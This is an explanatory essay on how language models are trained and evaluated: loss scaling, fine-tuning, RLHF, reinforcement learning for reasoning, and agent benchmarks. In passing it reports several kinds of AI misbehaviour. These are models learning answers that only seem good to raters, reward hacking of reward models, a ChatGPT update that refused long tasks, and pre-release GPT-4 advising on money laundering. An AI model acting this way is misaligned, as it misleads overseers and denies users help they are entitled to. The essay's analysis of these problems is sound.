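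The US House Science Committee took this to mean that rigorous statistics had "debunked" emergent abilities, which goes too far. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress. All-or-nothing scores are also often the ones that matter in practice, because an almost correct sum is of little use.

Woodside's strongest objection is that the Stanford researchers worked out their smoother measures after others had found the jumps, and explaining a jump afterwards is easier than forecasting one. Addition can be scored digit by digit, but it is far from obvious what the equivalent would be for helping someone plan a biological attack, which the RAND Corporation could assess only by having teams spend hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans. The mirage paper gives good reason to doubt that abilities appear suddenly, but policymakers can't use it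 to predict them.

OpenAI's loss figures allow a check on real models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability a model gave the correct token was 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. No one could infer from the rise from 40% to 47% that the model would produce new mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, commented, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, so outsiders have a level to watch but still don't know which abilities to prepare for.

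Even forecasts of the loss itself are less secure than the scaling laws suggest. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, found that the loss in OpenAI's figures began falling faster in February 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and that the company's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the faster fall may show one company catching up, and the pace could slow again. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

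Others doubt the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train on more code. Ivanov found some evidence against the worry about code, though not from OpenAI's models. He tested 19 models with public parameters on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the choice of text made little difference to his results.

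Models with similar losses can differ substantially in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in reply to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be when pre-training ends, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on AI development on it.

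A falling loss is good evidence that a developer's base models are becoming stronger overall, but its products may still be improving when the loss is unchanged. A high loss can also mislead. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter.

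## Whether next-word prediction still describes the models people use

When asked "What is the capital of France?", GPT-3 answered "(2 points)". This was a sensible prediction, since a base model treats the question as text to continue. Woodside and Toner open CSET's second article with failures like this one to explain why developers train a model further. Experts can get an answer from a base model with a carefully written prompt, but most people can't. Other failures are dangerous. Pre-release versions of GPT-4, for example, gave advice on laundering money and buying unlicensed guns.

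Woodside and Toner conclude that most LLMs in use can't really be described as predicting the next word "based exclusively on internet text". The word "exclusively" matters because some kinds of further training change only the text that a model learns to predict, while others don't train it to predict text.

### Training on chosen examples

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect texts that show the behaviour they want and train the model on them with the same guess, check and update procedure as in pre-training. For a general chatbot, each text pairs an instruction with a good response, written by a person or by a more advanced model. After training on enough of these pairs, "Paris" becomes a more likely continuation of the question about France than "(2 points)".

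The model already learned the fact about Paris in pre-training, so the examples mainly teach it to respond to a question with an answer, and a fairly small dataset is enough for that. According to Woodside and Toner, nobody could produce enough such examples to train an LLM from scratch.

The loss is still −ln p, so a model with only this extra training remains a next-word predictor, but it now predicts text that its developers chose. Good examples are expensive. The standard method also can only make the examples in the dataset more likely, so developers can't use it to mark an output as especially bad.

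### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning can push a model away from bad outputs, but it needs a score for every output. In the board game Go, a program can check who won, but no one can write a program that checks whether an answer is helpful and harmless. OpenAI therefore developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which derives the score from people's judgements.

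The process starts with a prompt and two answers from the model. A human annotator picks the better one, following the developer's instructions. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes in a text and gives it a number. Woodside and Toner leave out the mathematics, but the usual formula for turning two scores, s₁ and s₂, into a prediction of the annotator's choice is

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

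If the reward model gives the first answer 1.5 and the second 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the first. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference. If the annotator did choose the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training adjusts the scores by much more, moving them towards the opposite order.

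The LLM then writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. The training program adjusts the LLM's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. At this stage there is no correct next word to compare with the LLM's output.

Annotators can recognise a good answer even if they couldn't write it themselves. But they make mistakes and disagree, and their job gets harder as models improve. For example, few people can properly check a summary of a very long document. Woodside and Toner warn that a model trained to win annotators' approval may learn to produce answers that only seem good.

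### Using a model as the rater

Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a model for part of the rating. Anthropic starts with a model that RLHF has made so helpful that it obeys harmful instructions, and gives it prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. The model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a written list of principles, the "constitution", and Anthropic fine-tunes it on the rewritten versions. Finally, a model compares pairs of answers as a human annotator would, and Anthropic uses its choices to train the reward model.

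This is cheaper and faster than paying people, and developers hope that models will eventually be able to judge work that people can't. But people still write the principles, and in the version that Woodside and Toner describe, they also supply the ratings that make the model helpful to begin with.

None of these methods guarantees how a model will behave in untested situations. Developers use them because they seem to work. In late 2023, an update appeared to make ChatGPT "lazier", more likely to refuse long tasks, which OpenAI presumably hadn't intended. Users can also trick a model into giving forbidden answers, and further fine-tuning can undo earlier fine-tuning, sometimes by accident. Woodside and Toner infer that fine-tuning leaves harmful abilities in place and mostly keeps the model from displaying them.

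### One token at a time, with a different goal

A fine-tuned chatbot produces text one token at a time, as a base model does, so "next-word prediction" still describes it mechanically.

Reinforcement learning changes what a model's probabilities mean. When a base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, it is estimating how often text like this continues with "Paris". After reinforcement learning, the same 0.9 reflects which answers earned high scores in training and no longer estimates what any body of text contains, so "prediction" is a slightly misleading name for what the model does.

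In *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024), the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that "next-word prediction" was becoming an outdated description of language models. He found it ironic that ChatGPT had made the phrase popular, since it was the first major language model to depart from pure prediction. He expected the gap between a finished model and a "statistical map of the Internet" to widen as developers used more reinforcement learning.

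However, Ball wrote that RLHF usually changes a model's parameters only slightly, and that models in 2024 were still largely representations of the internet. He also reported that the base version of GPT-4 scored 90% on a microeconomics exam and the RLHF version 77%, although the two did about equally well across a wide range of tests. Human feedback had made GPT-4 more pleasant to use but not more capable. Ball's forecast therefore depended on other kinds of reinforcement learning, particularly for reasoning.

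### Rewards for correct answers

The best-documented example came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a base model on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compared final answers to maths problems with the known ones and ran tests on code. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. The researchers gave it no worked solutions to imitate.

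For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the program judged each against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, the reward for correctness averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. On that reward alone, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

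On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. But it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at tasks such as writing.

Guo and colleagues added supervised fine-tuning and reward models for preferences to produce a usable product, DeepSeek-R1. The finished model scored 79.8% on the AIME, hardly better than before, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to general instructions, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. The researchers had avoided reward models for the reasoning problems because an LLM can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. They consider it an open challenge to extend this kind of training to tasks whose results can't be checked reliably.

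R1 is strong evidence for Ball's forecast, because reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's results and not just how it behaves toward users. But Guo and colleagues write that the base model had "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which their training unlocked.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to get right only occasionally. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. A model that succeeds with probability p on each try has this chance of at least one success in k tries:

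pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, a single try almost always fails, but 128 tries include a success 92% of the time.

In maths, coding and problems with images, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one try at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one science-heavy benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 tries than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made good solutions easier to reach without creating new ones, and had even put some out of reach. Fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve. CSET's second article suggests almost the opposite, because it presents imitation as the method that limits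 how well a model can perform.

This test could reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a correct answer only if another model judged its reasoning correct too. Under this rule, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every number of tries up to 1,024.

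That reply weakens the evidence from competition maths, but much of the original finding still holds. Wen and colleagues tested one pair of models and found little or no such advantage on three other benchmarks. Yue and colleagues had also read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from a set of school maths questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base models also overtook the trained ones in coding, where guesswork almost never passes a full set of tests.

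Later work has mostly supported a moderate version of Yue and colleagues' view. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the versions they started from, which could already reason at length. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often. Problems that the starting version got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

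There are exceptions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model that solved none of a family of artificial puzzles in 128 tries each, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch and found that reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model improved its results at both one try and 32. They saw narrowing only when supervised fine-tuning came first, and they attribute it to the fine-tuning. I'd be wary of that explanation, because the test was small and Yue and colleagues' maths models, which had also skipped supervised fine-tuning, still fell behind, often at more than 32 tries.

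 That leaves the cause of the narrowing unsettled.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement learning makes that solution common. If it has mastered every component skill but never combines them successfully, training can stall, as happens when all 16 answers are wrong. In Qu's experiments with small models, a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills was enough to start learning.

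In the models that outside researchers can study, pre-training and imitation seem to supply most of a model's ability, and reinforcement learning makes that ability dependable. Those models are small by commercial standards, so the balance could differ in the leading models.

The successes of the leading models can't settle whether next-word prediction still describes them. An OpenAI model has solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but that result reflects all of its training and doesn't show how much pre-training contributed.

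Even with more tries, a base model may never produce a solution that requires a very long argument if that solution is possible in principle but extremely unlikely. Reliability can therefore matter more than it seems to.

### Agents and compounding errors

Woodside and Toner's third article for CSET explains how other software can act on what a model writes. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight between two cities. The model writes a search command in an agreed format. The software around the model, called scaffolding, recognises the command, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues, perhaps with a command to open a page. The model still only produces tokens, but the scaffolding carries out some of them as commands. By 2024 researchers had connected LLMs to web browsers, robots and chemistry equipment in this way.

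Woodside and Toner thought agents could take actions easily enough but were held back by their difficulty in adapting when something went wrong. Longer plans fail more often when one failed step can ruin them. If steps are independent and all must succeed, the chance of completing the task is the success rate for one step raised to the power of the number of steps. At 95% per step, an agent completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time.

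An agent can succeed more often without making fewer mistakes if it corrects the ones it makes. If an agent that gets 95% of its steps right notices and repairs four out of five of its errors, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. This works only for mistakes that the agent can detect and reverse. For example, it can correct a faulty formula in a spreadsheet, but it may not be able to get a payment back.

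In early 2024, Woodside and Toner judged that agents had "largely not been reliable enough to deploy in real-life use cases". *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test of that judgement. It uses 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, that professionals had already completed in a median time of 11.5 hours. An agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

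In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a best figure of 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for the company's previous Fable model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At least for whole projects of this kind, the 2024 judgement still held after a year and a half, but it was out of date within about 13 more months.

Compounding helps explain how the score could rise so fast. If every project took 20 equally difficult steps, raising the reliability of each step from about 83% to about 96% would raise the score from 2.5% to 41.3%. Real projects aren't so uniform, but a moderate improvement at each step can still produce a very large one in finished work. The index doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffolding, a question Woodside and Toner had left open. Both probably contributed,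 since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 checks its own work and can coordinate hundreds of other agents.

With a score of 41.3%, most of the projects still fell short. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that requires dealing with other people, so the index doesn't test whether an agent can handle a client who changes the brief halfway through. A client who can't tell acceptable from unacceptable work also has to pay someone to check all of it.
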